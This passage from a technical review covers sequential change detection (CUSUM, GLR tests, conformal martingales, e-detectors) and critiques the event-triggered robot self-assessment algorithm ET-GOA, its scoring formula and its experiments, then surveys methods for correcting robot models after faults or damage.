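CUSUM detects mild shifts more than ten times as fast as a threshold on single readings, but this advantage disappears by the time the shift reaches three standard deviations. At four, one reading is usually enough to cross the single-reading threshold, while this CUSUM typically needs two or three. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of four standard deviations would also react in under 1.5 seconds, but it would be slower on mild shifts.

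A designer who expects both kinds of fault can run a CUSUM and a single-reading threshold side by side, each set to one false trigger every two hours. Together they detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 14 seconds and a shift of four standard deviations in about 1.5 seconds. This seems worthwhile, since running both adds only one comparison per check.

Monitoring more indicators also adds little delay. Monitoring three indicators for shifts in either direction takes six CUSUMs, each set to one false trigger every six hours. They detect a shift of one standard deviation in one indicator in about 17 seconds, compared with nine minutes for the corrected single-check thresholds.

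### What an average run length leaves out

If a CUSUM or a fixed threshold averages one false trigger an hour, the chance of at least one in a ten-minute mission is about 15%. The chance can be higher for other methods with the same average. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a method may often trigger falsely early on and still have a long average run length, if its other runs are long enough.

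A designer can also start from the delay. If a robot has to notice a shift of one standard deviation within ten seconds on average, the best CUSUM will produce a false trigger about every 13 minutes. If that is too often, the designer needs better predictions or a better indicator, because no other threshold rule will do much better.

Correlated errors are the hardest part of applying the theory to a moving robot. The total in a CUSUM rises steadily during a long, harmless drift, so a threshold calculated for independent errors gives far too many false triggers. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the limit on delay still applies to dependent data if the average log-likelihood ratio settles to a constant. But the designer has to include the correlation in f₀ and f₁, and the constant can be small. With a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive errors, a lasting shift of one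 standard deviation carries about a nineteenth as much information per reading as it would with independent errors. Detecting it at one false trigger an hour takes several minutes instead of 16 seconds, because it is fairly ordinary for a robot to run slightly behind schedule for 20 seconds.

### When the size of the change is unknown

The size of the gap that debris or a failing motor will open between a robot's predictions and its readings isn't known in advance. A generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates it from the data. For every possible starting time, the test finds the shift that best fits the readings since then, and it triggers when the highest score passes a threshold. With Gaussian errors, n readings that average m standard deviations from the prediction score nm²/2. Thirteen readings averaging 1 score 6.5, and three readings averaging 2.1 score about the same, so one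 test can detect both slow and sudden faults.

Lorden's paper also shows that, in this version, the GLR test achieves the delay log(average run length)/D for whatever shift occurs, again as the average run length grows, for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. At practical run lengths, this flexibility adds some delay. If the smallest shift of interest is half a standard deviation in either direction, Lorden's bound requires a threshold of about 12.8 for one false trigger an hour, and a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 26 seconds to detect. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call the bound overly pessimistic in most cases, so the actual delay should be shorter.

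The GLR test also takes more computation, because the number of possible starting times to check grows with every reading. Lorden and Moshe Pollak later proposed a simpler adaptive CUSUM, which estimates the shift from earlier readings and uses the estimate to score the next one. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) uses an adaptive CUSUM limited to a window of recent data, and analyses its performance by the same two measures, average run length and expected delay.

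### When normal behaviour is unknown

f₀ is rarely known exactly either, and small errors in it can make false triggers much more frequent. Suppose f₀ comes from a simulator that slightly overestimates speed, so that a healthy robot averages half a standard deviation behind schedule. A CUSUM set for one false trigger an hour would then fire about every 56 seconds, because this constant error affects the test in the same way as a lasting shift of 0.5 standard deviations.

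The robot could learn its normal behaviour as it drives, but if the baseline keeps updating, faulty behaviour can become part of it. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes this problem when applying CUSUM to groups of agents that pool their observations. The reference value kept including samples from after the change, so it drifted towards the new value and the CUSUM statistic stopped growing.

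If only part of the distribution is unknown, such as its spread, the designer can build a test that doesn't depend on that part. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) gives a general method for building such tests and conditions under which their average run length can be approximated.

#### Conformal test martingales

Conformal methods need no formula for f₀ because they compare each new score only with earlier ones. A robot could compute a conformal p-value by ranking its latest surprise index among all the indices so far, breaking ties at random, and dividing the rank by the number of indices. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. This holds even if the robot misjudges its spread and all its indices are too low, since only their order matters.

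A conformal test martingale turns the p-values into a trigger by betting that they aren't uniform. The betting capital starts at 1, and after each check the software multiplies it by a number that depends on the p-value and averages 1 if the p-values are uniform. With one betting function that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to about a quarter of its previous value.

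If nothing has changed, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A robot that triggers at 20 therefore has at least a 95% chance of never triggering falsely, however long it runs. This is a stronger guarantee than any finite average run length.

But the capital shrinks quickly during normal operation. With the same betting function and one check a second, it falls by a factor of about 10²⁷ in the first minute. When a fault occurs, the capital has to recover from this loss before the robot can detect the fault. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the fault, so a fault after two hours may take twice as long to detect as one after one hour.

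#### E-detectors

An e-detector avoids the lost capital by starting a new bet at every reading. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines it as a statistic whose expected value when monitoring stops, if nothing has changed, is no greater than the expected number of readings until then. A robot that triggers when the value reaches 3,600 therefore averages at least 3,600 readings before a false trigger. This guarantee is exact and doesn't require the distribution to be Gaussian. The paper also derives explicit upper limits on the worst average delay for some versions.

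*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts that also limit how often false alarms occur. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the detection delay of these versions can grow with the square root of the average run length, which is much faster than logarithmic growth. Their own method restarts the bets and learns how to score the readings. Depending on how it weights the restarts, it controls either the chance of ever triggering falsely or the average run length. When it controls the average run length, its delay approaches the best possible value, log(average run length)/D, even though neither distribution is known. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a 5% limit on the chance of ever triggering falsely, the method was about 350 times faster than the older martingale at detecting the changes that occurred latest.

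These guarantees all have conditions that a robot can easily violate. The conformal methods require the scores to be exchangeable before the change, but errors that persist from one second to the next are not exchangeable. Driving from tarmac onto gravel also changes the scores, even if the robot is competent on both. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions the exchangeability assumption when the monitored system produces the scores itself and keeps learning, as a robot does if it updates its own world model. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) notes that the guarantee for conformal martingales holds only if the software decides when to stop from the p-values alone, without also using the raw data.

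### Results from robots

The most informative recent test is in *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026), which describes a hazard alarm for a wheeled robot driving off-road. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate the risk that a person would soon judge it unsafe to continue. Twice a second, the alarm updates a running total, called a CUSUM, by adding this risk score minus its normal level and a fixed margin. About 97% of normal frames score too low to exceed the margin, so they reduce the total. Kang and Seo set the total that triggers the alarm separately at each site, using two minutes of normal driving and allowing ten false alarms an hour.

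At five sites absent from the training data, the alarm detected 85 of 142 hazardous events. Of the 85 alarms, 64 came more than two seconds before the person took control. The median delay for detected events was 3.7 seconds, measured from the moment annotators judged it unsafe to continue. If the 57 missed events are included and counted as later than all the others, the median is at least 6.5 seconds. The alarm caught only 22% of events within three seconds.

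Kang and Seo also fed the same risk scores into other decision rules with the same budget. A threshold on single frames detected 53 events, an exponentially weighted average 37, a sliding sum 26 and a conformal martingale 16. The ranking fits the theory, since the risk tended to rise weakly over several seconds. The ranking is weaker evidence that CUSUM is best in general, because the team tested each rule at one setting and had tuned CUSUM's margin on the training sites. The slow recovery of older martingales may partly explain the martingale's poor result.

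CUSUM also stayed closest to the budget, with 7 to 13 false alarms an hour across sites, against 0 to 18 for the single-frame threshold. These rates come from very little driving, with about 32 CUSUM false alarms in total and only two at the site with the shortest recording. Two minutes of calibration is also short for a budget of one false alarm every six minutes, since a typical calibration drive should contain none. Kang and Seo don't claim CUSUM's optimality guarantees, because their learned score isn't a likelihood ratio.

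Missed events also complicate the comparison of delays elsewhere. In one setting of the collective-perception experiments, CUSUM detected 88% of changes and a rival detector 98%, but the rival reset more often without cause. When all agents could communicate, the rival's precision (the share of detections that were real) was about a quarter to a third of CUSUM's. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* notes that its delay figures exclude missed changes and need to be read together with the detection rate. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robot policies, accounts for missed failures by scoring each one as if the alarm had come at the end of the run. It reports false alarms through a separate accuracy score.

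The acceptable number of false triggers depends on how much loss each one causes. *RESCUE* (2026) uses ordinary execution logs to calculate a break-even false-alarm rate for robots that respond to an alarm by stopping and starting again. As a simplified example, suppose that 10% of runs would fail, that a monitor catches all of them, and that stopping each one early saves 60 seconds. If stopping a healthy run wastes 30 seconds, the monitor saves time overall as long as it stops fewer than 22% of healthy runs. If only 1% of runs would fail, the limit drops to about 2%.

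## Event-triggered outcome assessment: the algorithm and its tests

ET-GOA, short for Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, uses the simplest kind of trigger, a fixed threshold on a single reading.

### The algorithm line by line

Conlon and colleagues published the algorithm in 2023 and used it again in 2024, when they named its quick check Model Quality Assessment. In plain words, its 16 lines are:

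```
 1  input: world model M, task T, outcome targets Z,
           trigger threshold δ, list of indicators I
 2  simulate T in M from the starting state
 3  store the predicted states for every time step
 4  compute GOA from the simulated runs
 5  report GOA
 6  for each time step t:
 7      observe the robot's state
 8      look up the stored prediction for t
 9      MQA = lowest surprise index over the indicators
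10      if MQA is below δ:
11          simulate the rest of T from the current state
12          replace the stored predictions
13          compute GOA again
14          report GOA
15      otherwise:
16          continue
```

The user chooses the outcome targets, such as at most 60 seconds of driving. The designer chooses the threshold and the indicators.

The simulated runs in line 2 produce both the first confidence estimate and the predictions used in later checks, so those checks require no further simulation.

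Suppose the search robot has a 27 m route and drives at 0.5 m per second, so its simulated runs take about 54 seconds. After 20 seconds it reaches a 6 m stretch of loose rubble that its map doesn't show, and its speed halves. At 31 seconds it is 2.75 m behind the average simulated robot. If the predicted standard deviation is 1.5 m, the surprise index is 0.067, which is above the threshold of 0.05, so nothing happens. A second later the robot is 3 m behind, the index falls to 0.046, and lines 11 to 14 run, giving a detection delay of 12 seconds.

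Line 11 starts the new simulations at the robot's actual position, 13 m along the route. If the simulator now includes the rubble, the robot takes 12 seconds to cross the remaining 3 m of rubble and 22 seconds to drive the clear 11 m after it. With the 32 seconds already driven, the total is about 66 seconds.

Line 12 replaces the old predictions so that the robot doesn't immediately trigger another assessment. If it kept the old ones, it would be even further behind them at the next check and would trigger again. The new predictions begin where the robot is, so the index recovers if the simulator is now right.

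None of the algorithm's 16 lines corrects the world model. In the 2024 experiments, separate software added obstacles to the simulator when the robot sensed them, but this didn't trigger a reassessment because position was the only indicator. A robot could therefore have the rubble in its simulator before driving onto it, while the supervisor still saw the old estimate.

Line 14 sends a report after every reassessment, even if the estimate hasn't changed. The algorithm has no filter between trigger and report.

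### How GOA scores the simulated runs

GOA grew out of an earlier score, Outcome Assessment, which used the total reward of each simulated run. Reward is the number that a robot's planning software tries to maximise. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025), Conlon, Acharya and colleagues pointed out that a user who wants to set a minimum reward has to understand the reward function, and that rewards need not be proportional to what the user cares about. GOA instead scores outcomes that a user can name, such as waypoints reached or battery charge left.

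The software ranks the possible outcomes z so that higher values are better, and the user chooses a target z\*. It then computes two sums, called partial moments:

UPM = Σ (z − z\* + 1) · P(z), over outcomes at or above the target

LPM = Σ (z\* − z) · P(z), over outcomes at or below the target

P(z) is the share of simulated runs with outcome z. The upper partial moment, UPM, measures how far the good runs beat the target, and the lower partial moment, LPM, measures how far the bad runs miss it. Without the extra 1, a run that only just meets the target would add nothing to the UPM. For completion times, where less is better, z − z\* is the number of seconds to spare.

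*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* then converts the ratio of the two sums into a score with the standard sigmoid function:

GOA = 1 / (1 + e^(−UPM/LPM))

This formula can't have produced the paper's results. Neither sum can be negative, so their ratio is at least 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The score would therefore be 0.5 even if every simulated run failed. But the paper reports a confidence of "essentially zero" for a robot facing a wall, and "very bad confidence", a label used only for scores below 0.25, for one stopped by a box.

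The 2025 paper probably shows what the software did. It uses the same two sums but computes (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM), which runs from −1 to 1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that becomes:

GOA = UPM / (UPM + LPM)

The sigmoid gives the same result if its input is the logarithm of the ratio. The 2024 paper gives the ratio's range as negative to positive infinity. That is true of the logarithm but not of the ratio, so a missing logarithm would explain the discrepancy.

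### Five runs before and after an obstacle

The table shows both formulas applied to five simulated runs of the search robot's drive, with a target of 60 seconds. The second set of runs includes the rubble, and its times include the seconds already driven.

| | Before the rubble | With the rubble |
|---|---|---|
| Completion times (s) | 48, 51, 54, 57, 62 | 58, 63, 66, 71, 74 |
| Seconds to spare | 12, 9, 6, 3, −2 | 2, −3, −6, −11, −14 |
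| UPM | (13 + 10 + 7 + 4) / 5 = 6.8 | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |
| LPM | 2 / 5 = 0.4 | (3 + 6 + 11 + 14) / 5 = 6.8 |
| GOA, rescaled 2025 formula | 0.94, "very good confidence" | 0.08, "very bad confidence" |
| GOA, formula printed in 2024 | 1.00, "very good confidence" | 0.52, "fair confidence" |

The paper's labels are "very bad" below 0.25, "bad" from 0.25 to 0.4, "fair" from 0.4 to 0.6, "good" from 0.6 to 0.75 and "very good" above 0.75. With the printed formula, a supervisor would never see a label worse than "fair confidence". The remaining examples use the rescaled formula.

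GOA depends on how early or late the simulated runs are as well as how many meet the target, so it is not a probability of success. If nine runs take 59 seconds and one takes 100, the robot meets its target 90% of the time, but the one very late run lowers its score to 0.31, or "bad confidence". If four runs take 40 seconds and six take 61, the robot is late more often than not, but it scores 0.93 and reports "very good confidence". That may suit a task in which large delays do much more harm than small ones. For a strict deadline the score is misleading, and it would be better to report the share of runs that meet the deadline.

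The extra 1 in the UPM also makes the score depend on the units. When time is measured in minutes, the 1 stands for a minute instead of a second. The same five runs with rubble then score 0.65, which changes their label from "very bad confidence" to "good confidence". The 2025 paper avoids part of this problem by sorting outcomes into ranked classes, such as battery levels in steps of 10%, so that the 1 stands for one class, but the designer still has to choose how wide the classes are.

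Another choice is what completion time to assign to simulated robots that get stuck and never arrive, such as the simulation's time limit. If nine runs take 50 seconds and the tenth gets stuck, a two-minute limit gives a score of 0.62 ("good") and a ten-minute limit gives 0.15 ("very bad"), although the predicted behaviour is the same.

Ten runs can also be too few to reveal a real risk. If a robot has a 10% chance of being late, all ten runs will be on time in about a third of assessments. The LPM is then 0 and the robot gets the highest possible score, whether the runs finish one second early or thirty.

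### The delivery tests of 2023

In the grid-world delivery experiment, when the obstacles moved partway through, ET-GOA led to significantly more deliveries than choosing a goal at random (p = 0.0001) or running GOA only once, at the start (p < 0.0001).

The robot had learned to reach each goal by trial and error on an empty grid, because the experimenters didn't want it to learn how to cope with obstacles. It had therefore never learned to drive around a crater. Dust zones usually lay near craters, and enough crater hits ended the delivery. Choosing the right goal was the robot's main defence, so a better confidence estimate led directly to more deliveries. A robot that could avoid craters would probably gain less from a better estimate.

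None of the three versions reassessed on a schedule, so the experiment can't show that waiting for a surprise works as well as recomputing every few steps.

In the test where the course became easier or harder partway through, the robot's confidence differed most clearly between the easy and hard courses at the start. The t statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error, was 110 at the start, 27.7 after the first change and 37.5 after the second. One likely reason is that the robot knew about every obstacle at the start, but after a change it knew only about those it could see within ten squares. The paper does not report how many steps passed between a change and the new estimate.

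### Model quality in simulation and on a real robot

The 2024 experiments first tested whether MQA falls when the world model is wrong. A simulated robot modelled on the Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled research vehicle, followed fixed waypoints. In the first condition, it crossed a zone that halved its speed and added random noise to its velocity, and its world model included the zone. In the second, it crossed the same zone, but its world model omitted it. In the third, an unexpected wall blocked the route.

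The experimenters then repeated the test with a real Jackal on drives of about 4 m. Uneven sandbags replaced the noisy zone, and a large cardboard box replaced the wall. Each condition had 20 runs in simulation and 20 on the real robot. The table gives the mean MQA over whole runs.

| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough zone, known to the world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough zone, unknown to the world model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
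| Blocked path, unknown to the world model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

All the differences between conditions were significant, both in simulation and on the real robot. The first two rows are the most useful comparison because the robot drove over the same ground in both, and only its information about that ground differed. MQA was therefore responding to errors in the model, not just to rough terrain.

The values in the first row are suspiciously high. If the predictions had the right spread, the lowest of three independent surprise indices would average 0.25. An average near 0.9 means that the predictions were much wider than the robot's real variation, probably partly because the software imposed a minimum standard deviation of 1 m in at least some of the simulations. Height is also a poor indicator on a nearly flat floor, since it almost never differs from its predicted value.

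When the real robot crossed unexpected sandbags, MQA averaged 0.60. At a standard deviation of 1 m, that corresponds to an error of about half a metre, whereas a threshold of 0.05 requires an error of 2 m. The robot might well have crossed the sandbags without triggering a reassessment. The paper reports average MQA for these runs and not the number of triggers, so the table shows that MQA fell on the sandbags, but not that it would have triggered a reassessment in time.

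### What a higher threshold costs and gains

Another simulated course had both problems on one route. The robot reached the rough zone after about 20 seconds and the wall after about 40. Its world model contained neither at the start. A sensor with a 2 m range detected each in turn, and the software added it to the simulator.

The experimenters tested seven trigger thresholds: 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The reported statistics imply 140 runs, or 20 at each threshold. At a threshold of 0, the robot never reassessed, so it kept its first estimate throughout. At 1, it behaved much like a robot that reassesses on a schedule.

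If the predicted standard deviation is 1 m, a threshold of 0.1 triggers a reassessment when the position error reaches 1.64 m, a threshold of 0.5 at 0.67 m, and a threshold of 0.9 at 0.13 m. A robot that falls behind by 0.1 m every second would reach these errors after about 16, 7 and 1 seconds respectively.

To measure accuracy, the experimenters also computed GOA at every time step as a reference. The reference started high, dropped at the rough zone and fell almost to zero at the wall. At each step they squared the difference between the reference and the robot's most recent estimate, then averaged the results. For example, if a robot still reports 0.9 after the reference has fallen to 0.4, its squared error is 0.25 at every step until it reassesses.

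Higher thresholds correlated with smaller errors (−0.75) and with a larger share of task time spent on assessment (0.86). The signs of both correlations were almost certain in advance, because a robot that reassesses at every opportunity has to agree closely with a reference computed at every step and spend the most time computing.

A designer needs to know how much accuracy a low threshold already provides, and a correlation doesn't show that. Error might fall steeply between thresholds of 0 and 0.1 and then level off, or it might fall evenly all the way to 1. The paper concludes that a threshold close to zero gave a good trade-off, which suggests an early drop. The demonstrations used a threshold of 0.05, based on initial studies. That value wasn't one of the seven thresholds in the main test, where the lowest non-zero threshold was 0.1.

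The error measure also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. An estimate of 0.9 when the reference is 0.4 counts the same as an estimate of 0.4 when the reference is 0.9, although only the first encourages a supervisor to leave a struggling robot alone. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would be more informative for a search robot.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* suggests adapting the threshold to the mission. A Mars rover might use a high threshold to catch unexpected events early, and a food-delivery robot a low one to avoid needless delays. These choices make sense in terms of risk, but a rover's limited onboard computing power would be a reason to assess less often. The paper also suggests changing the threshold or the indicators during a mission, for example near known obstacles, and leaves both ideas to future work.

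Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 paper reports detection delays or false-trigger rates. The error and the computing time partly reflect them, since a late trigger increases the error and a false trigger adds computing time. But the averages don't show whether a threshold had a low error because it detected the wall quickly or because it triggered so often that one trigger happened to come just after the wall.

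Every unexpected event in the 2024 tests, from the rough zone to the cardboard box, made the task harder or impossible. A fuller test would include harmless surprises, such as a robot getting ahead of schedule or being slowed by grass with plenty of time to spare, and would count how often they triggered a reassessment that changed nothing.

### The ten demonstrations

In the ten live demonstrations, the supervisor helped a robot past a cardboard box. The experimenters set the trigger threshold to 0.05 and the target to 100 seconds. Unlike the 60-second target in the simulations, this one included the time the robot spent assessing itself. A random planner drew a new path for each run.

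The robot's camera detected the box, but the reassessment started only later, when the stopped robot's position no longer matched the predictions.

The supervisor's screen showed a map, the robot's position, its MQA and its latest GOA. It also had a button for requesting a new assessment at any time. The button backs up the trigger, since a supervisor may notice a problem that the indicators miss.

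The supervisor had helped design the system and steered by live video, so he could probably have seen the box without any report. An experiment to test whether the reports help would need supervisors who don't know what is coming, some with the reports and some without. It would also need situations that are hard to judge by eye, such as a route that looks clear but will take too long.

### How much the accuracy figure proves

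The 2024 paper calls the GOA computed at every step "ground truth", but it comes from the same world model as the estimates it is meant to check. Suppose the model assumes a fresh battery and predicts a 50-second drive, but the real robot's battery is weak and the drive takes 70 seconds. A robot that recomputed GOA every second could match the "ground truth" perfectly and still be overconfident for most of the drive. The reported error therefore measures how well event-triggered assessment approximates constant reassessment, not how well either predicts success.

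A check against outcomes would compare the robot's confidence with whether it reached the goal in time. The course in the threshold experiment couldn't support such a check, because the wall blocked the path in every run and the robot had no way around it, so every run would have ended in failure whatever the robot reported. A useful course would let the robot succeed in some runs and fail in others, so the experimenters could see whether high scores went with success. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually hard to tell whether a competency assessment is correct.

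Several other choices made the task easier than a real mission. The experimenters attached printed markers, called AR tags, to the obstacles so that the robot could identify each one accurately. This kept object recognition errors from affecting the results, which is reasonable in a first test. But real debris has no tags, and a robot that mistook a concrete block for an empty box would run its simulation with the wrong obstacle. The paper gives nearly the same example in its discussion of future work.

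The tests also used more accurate position data than a robot would usually have in the field. The simulator supplied the exact position, and in the laboratory a motion-capture system tracked the real robot with external cameras. A search robot in a damaged building would have to estimate its own position. If that estimate drifted by 2 m, the robot could trigger a reassessment even though it was where it should be. An error in the other direction could hide a real delay.

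The experimenters also switched off replanning and obstacle avoidance, so the robot stopped at anything in its way. This made it easier to tell whether a change in the results came from the assessment or from the driving. But it also made the blocked-path tests unusually clear-cut, since a blocked robot that can't replan is certain to miss its target. If the robot could drive around debris, it might lose anywhere from five to fifty seconds, and GOA would have to distinguish short delays from long ones.

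Replanning would also complicate the trigger. A planned detour would take the robot off its predicted path, and after a metre or two the surprise index would fall as if something had gone wrong. The software would have to rerun its simulation whenever the plan changed, or predict which detours the robot might take. Most field robots replan often, so this may be the largest gap between the experiments and ordinary use.

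### Follow-up studies

The same research group has continued the work, but no outside team appears to have repeated the ET-GOA experiments.

The aircraft paper extends GOA to a simulated fixed-wing drone that surveys several sites in a 60-second flight. Its world model is a neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control inputs. Conlon and colleagues compared calm and windy conditions and found that GOA captured changes in the drone's ability to achieve its mission outcomes. This suggests that GOA doesn't depend on a hand-built simulator. But the paper tests the outcome score and not the trigger, because its scenario concerns a supervisor deciding whether to launch.

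In the group's study *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, 155 people supervised a robot, but they too received its reports only before the task.

*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* is more relevant. In this study, 21 participants explored an area with a real ground robot that predicted its competence beforehand and updated the prediction as it went. The researchers wanted to know whether this helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. A search-and-rescue supervisor faces a similar situation, but the project's summary gives no results.

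In *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*, Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025) took competency-aware robots to the Mars Desert Research Station, a mock Mars base in Utah. Ahmed and Szafir, who co-wrote both ET-GOA papers, also took part in this study, so it extends the group's own work rather than independently replicating it.

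## From trigger to report: correcting the model and the time it takes

The search robot's surprise index triggers a reassessment 32 seconds into the drive, when the robot is 13 m along its 27 m route and 3 m behind its predictions. If it simulates the remaining 14 m without adding the rubble to its model, the simulated robots drive at the full 0.5 m per second and arrive at 60 seconds, exactly on target. The real robot will take 66 seconds. The new estimate includes the time already lost but makes the same error as the original for the rest of the route.

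The robot then falls behind its new predictions in the same way. If the new predictions have the same spread as the old ones, the next trigger comes at 44 seconds, just as the robot leaves the rubble. The estimate reaches 66 seconds only at that point, because the robot has now passed the stretch that the model got wrong.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) calls this kind of persistent gap "metric mismatch" and illustrates it with a planner that underestimates the effort of crossing a band of ice missing from its model. It suggests dividing actual effort by predicted effort over a sliding window and recalibrating if the ratio stays high. For the search robot, the ratio of actual to predicted travel time on the rubble is 2. But doubling the predicted time for the whole remaining route puts the finish at 88 seconds, which is far too late an estimate because only 3 m of rubble is left. To correct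 the model properly, the robot needs to find out why it is behind.

### One gap, three possible causes

The same 3 m gap could come from a change in the surroundings, damage to the robot or a faulty sensor.

| Cause | True situation at 32 seconds | Correction | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m of rubble | At 13 m, with 3 m of rubble left | Add the rubble to the map | 66 s |
| Damaged drive that halves the robot's speed | At 13 m, slow for the rest of the route | Lower the speed of the simulated robot | 88 s |
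| Position sensor that reads 3 m short | At 16 m, on schedule | Correct or ignore the sensor | 54 s |

With a target of 60 seconds, the robot will be late in the first two cases and on time in the third. It can't distinguish these cases by its position reading alone, so it needs other evidence. A camera might show the rubble, a slow wheel on clear ground would suggest a damaged drive, and a second position sensor might contradict the first.

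In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) measured how much a camera image helps to diagnose a humanoid robot's failures. When their monitor detected abnormal movement, a language model received a summary of the unusual joint readings and ranked the likely causes from a list of 21. In 16 real failures, the right cause was among its top three suggestions 14 times without an image and 16 times with one. The image helped to distinguish outside disturbances, such as contact with an obstacle, from faults in the robot. The diagnosis comes after the failure and is meant for engineers, so it would not be ready in time to correct a simulation during the task.

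### Updating the map

The robot in the ET-GOA experiments added obstacles to its simulator as it sensed them. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) covers changes the robot makes itself, such as moving an object that its map still shows in the old place. Quartey's system, REALM, keeps an editable 3D model of the scene and predicts what a planned action will move. It then corrects only the affected part of the model, so the next instruction starts from an updated scene.

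A model with the obstacle's correct shape and position may still be inadequate if the robot can't tell whether the obstacle is concrete or cardboard. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* suggests that the supervisor could supply these details. The search robot could also measure how the rubble affects its driving, since it has just spent 12 seconds driving on it at half speed.

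### Estimating what the damage has changed

If a robot is damaged, its map may still be right, but the simulated robot may be stronger, lighter or faster than the real one. One way to correct the simulation is to estimate the physical parameters that have changed. The method in *Adaptive-MHE* (2026) cuts recorded motion into short clips and simulates each clip with many candidate values for the robot's mass, balance and motor properties. It repeatedly adjusts the candidates to reduce the squared difference between simulated and real motion. It also penalizes values far from the originals, because several sets of values may fit a short recording equally well.

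Multiple-model estimation instead starts with a fixed set of candidate models of the robot and compares their predictions with what happens. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) applies this to legged robots, using simulated models with different loads on the left and right. In a hardware test, the robot reached its goal after a 2.3 kg load was added to its right side. It fell towards the load when the same type of planner used an uncorrected model.

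Other methods adapt the robot without estimating any physical quantity. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls these methods implicit, because a neural network compresses recent motion into a code that the control policy uses directly. The code may be enough to keep the robot walking, but it is harder to use in a new competence assessment than an estimate of mass or motor strength, because a physics simulator has no setting for it.

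Correcting the model can take seconds or minutes. In a test described in *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026), the software identified a failing thruster about two seconds after the fault began, then estimated how much of its effectiveness remained. It assumed that only one thruster could fail at a time. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) reports 89% accuracy in identifying leg damage over 18 tests, but identification took ten minutes on average, too long to help during a one-minute drive.

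### Recovering without a diagnosis

A robot can sometimes find another way to move without knowing what is broken. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) showed this with a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. Before deployment, they used a simulator to build a map of about 13,000 gaits and the predicted speed of each. When the robot's performance dropped, it tried a promising gait, measured its speed and revised the predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until a gait reached at least 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait after these revisions.

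After damage such as an unpowered or missing leg, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find a new gait. The damaged robot moved at only about 0.04 m per second with a standard gait, but typically reached 0.17 to 0.24 m per second with the new ones. Two years later, *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) extended the approach so that a robot could recover while continuing its task among obstacles.

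This search produces a working gait and a measured speed. A supervisor would still need to know whether the robot can meet the deadline at that speed and whether the new gait can handle stairs.

### Two short walks to assess the damage

Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, address that second problem for robots that keep their existing gait. They simulated four-legged Go2 robots and humanoid H1 robots with up to three weakened joints, extra weight and slippery feet. Finding out which terrain a damaged robot could still cross by simply trying every hazardous terrain four times took 32 to 36 runs per robot, and the robot fell in about half of them.

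Iqbal and Kumar instead gave each robot two short walks, called probes, on easier ground. For Go2, the candidates were flat ground, a 12° climb and a 26° descent. The software chose the probes that best predicted other damaged robots' success on hazards. During each probe, it recorded whether the robot succeeded, how long it took, how much energy it used, how its speed and pitch changed, and to what extent each leg's motors reached their torque limits.

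A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases, then compared these readings with those of 200 other damaged robots of the same type. The experimenters already had those robots' results on both the probes and the hazards. If a robot's legs strained on the gentle climb as several earlier robots' legs had, its predicted results on stairs would be close to theirs. The method predicted a chance of success and a travel time for each terrain.

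#### From terrain to route

To estimate a whole route, the software multiplies the chances of success for each stretch and adds up the travel times. The paper illustrates this with a robot that has a 0.71 chance on stairs, 0.85 on boxes, 0.68 on rough ground and 0.995 on a gentle slope:

- The direct route crosses all three hazards: 0.71 × 0.85 × 0.68 = 0.41.
- The mixed route crosses boxes and three slopes: 0.85 × 0.995³ = 0.84.
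- The detour crosses six slopes: 0.995⁶ = 0.97.

A route needs a predicted chance of success of at least 0.7 plus a safety margin. The planner chooses the fastest route that qualifies and declines the mission if none does. With a margin of 0.1, this robot would take the mixed route if it were faster than the detour, but with a margin of 0.2 only the detour qualifies.

Multiplying the chances allows for stretches that differ in average difficulty, but it assumes that how the robot does on one stretch doesn't affect how it does on the next. A real robot that stumbles off the boxes might start the next slope badly. The study couldn't test this, because it combined recorded results from separate terrains and never ran a complete route.

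#### What the risk target covers

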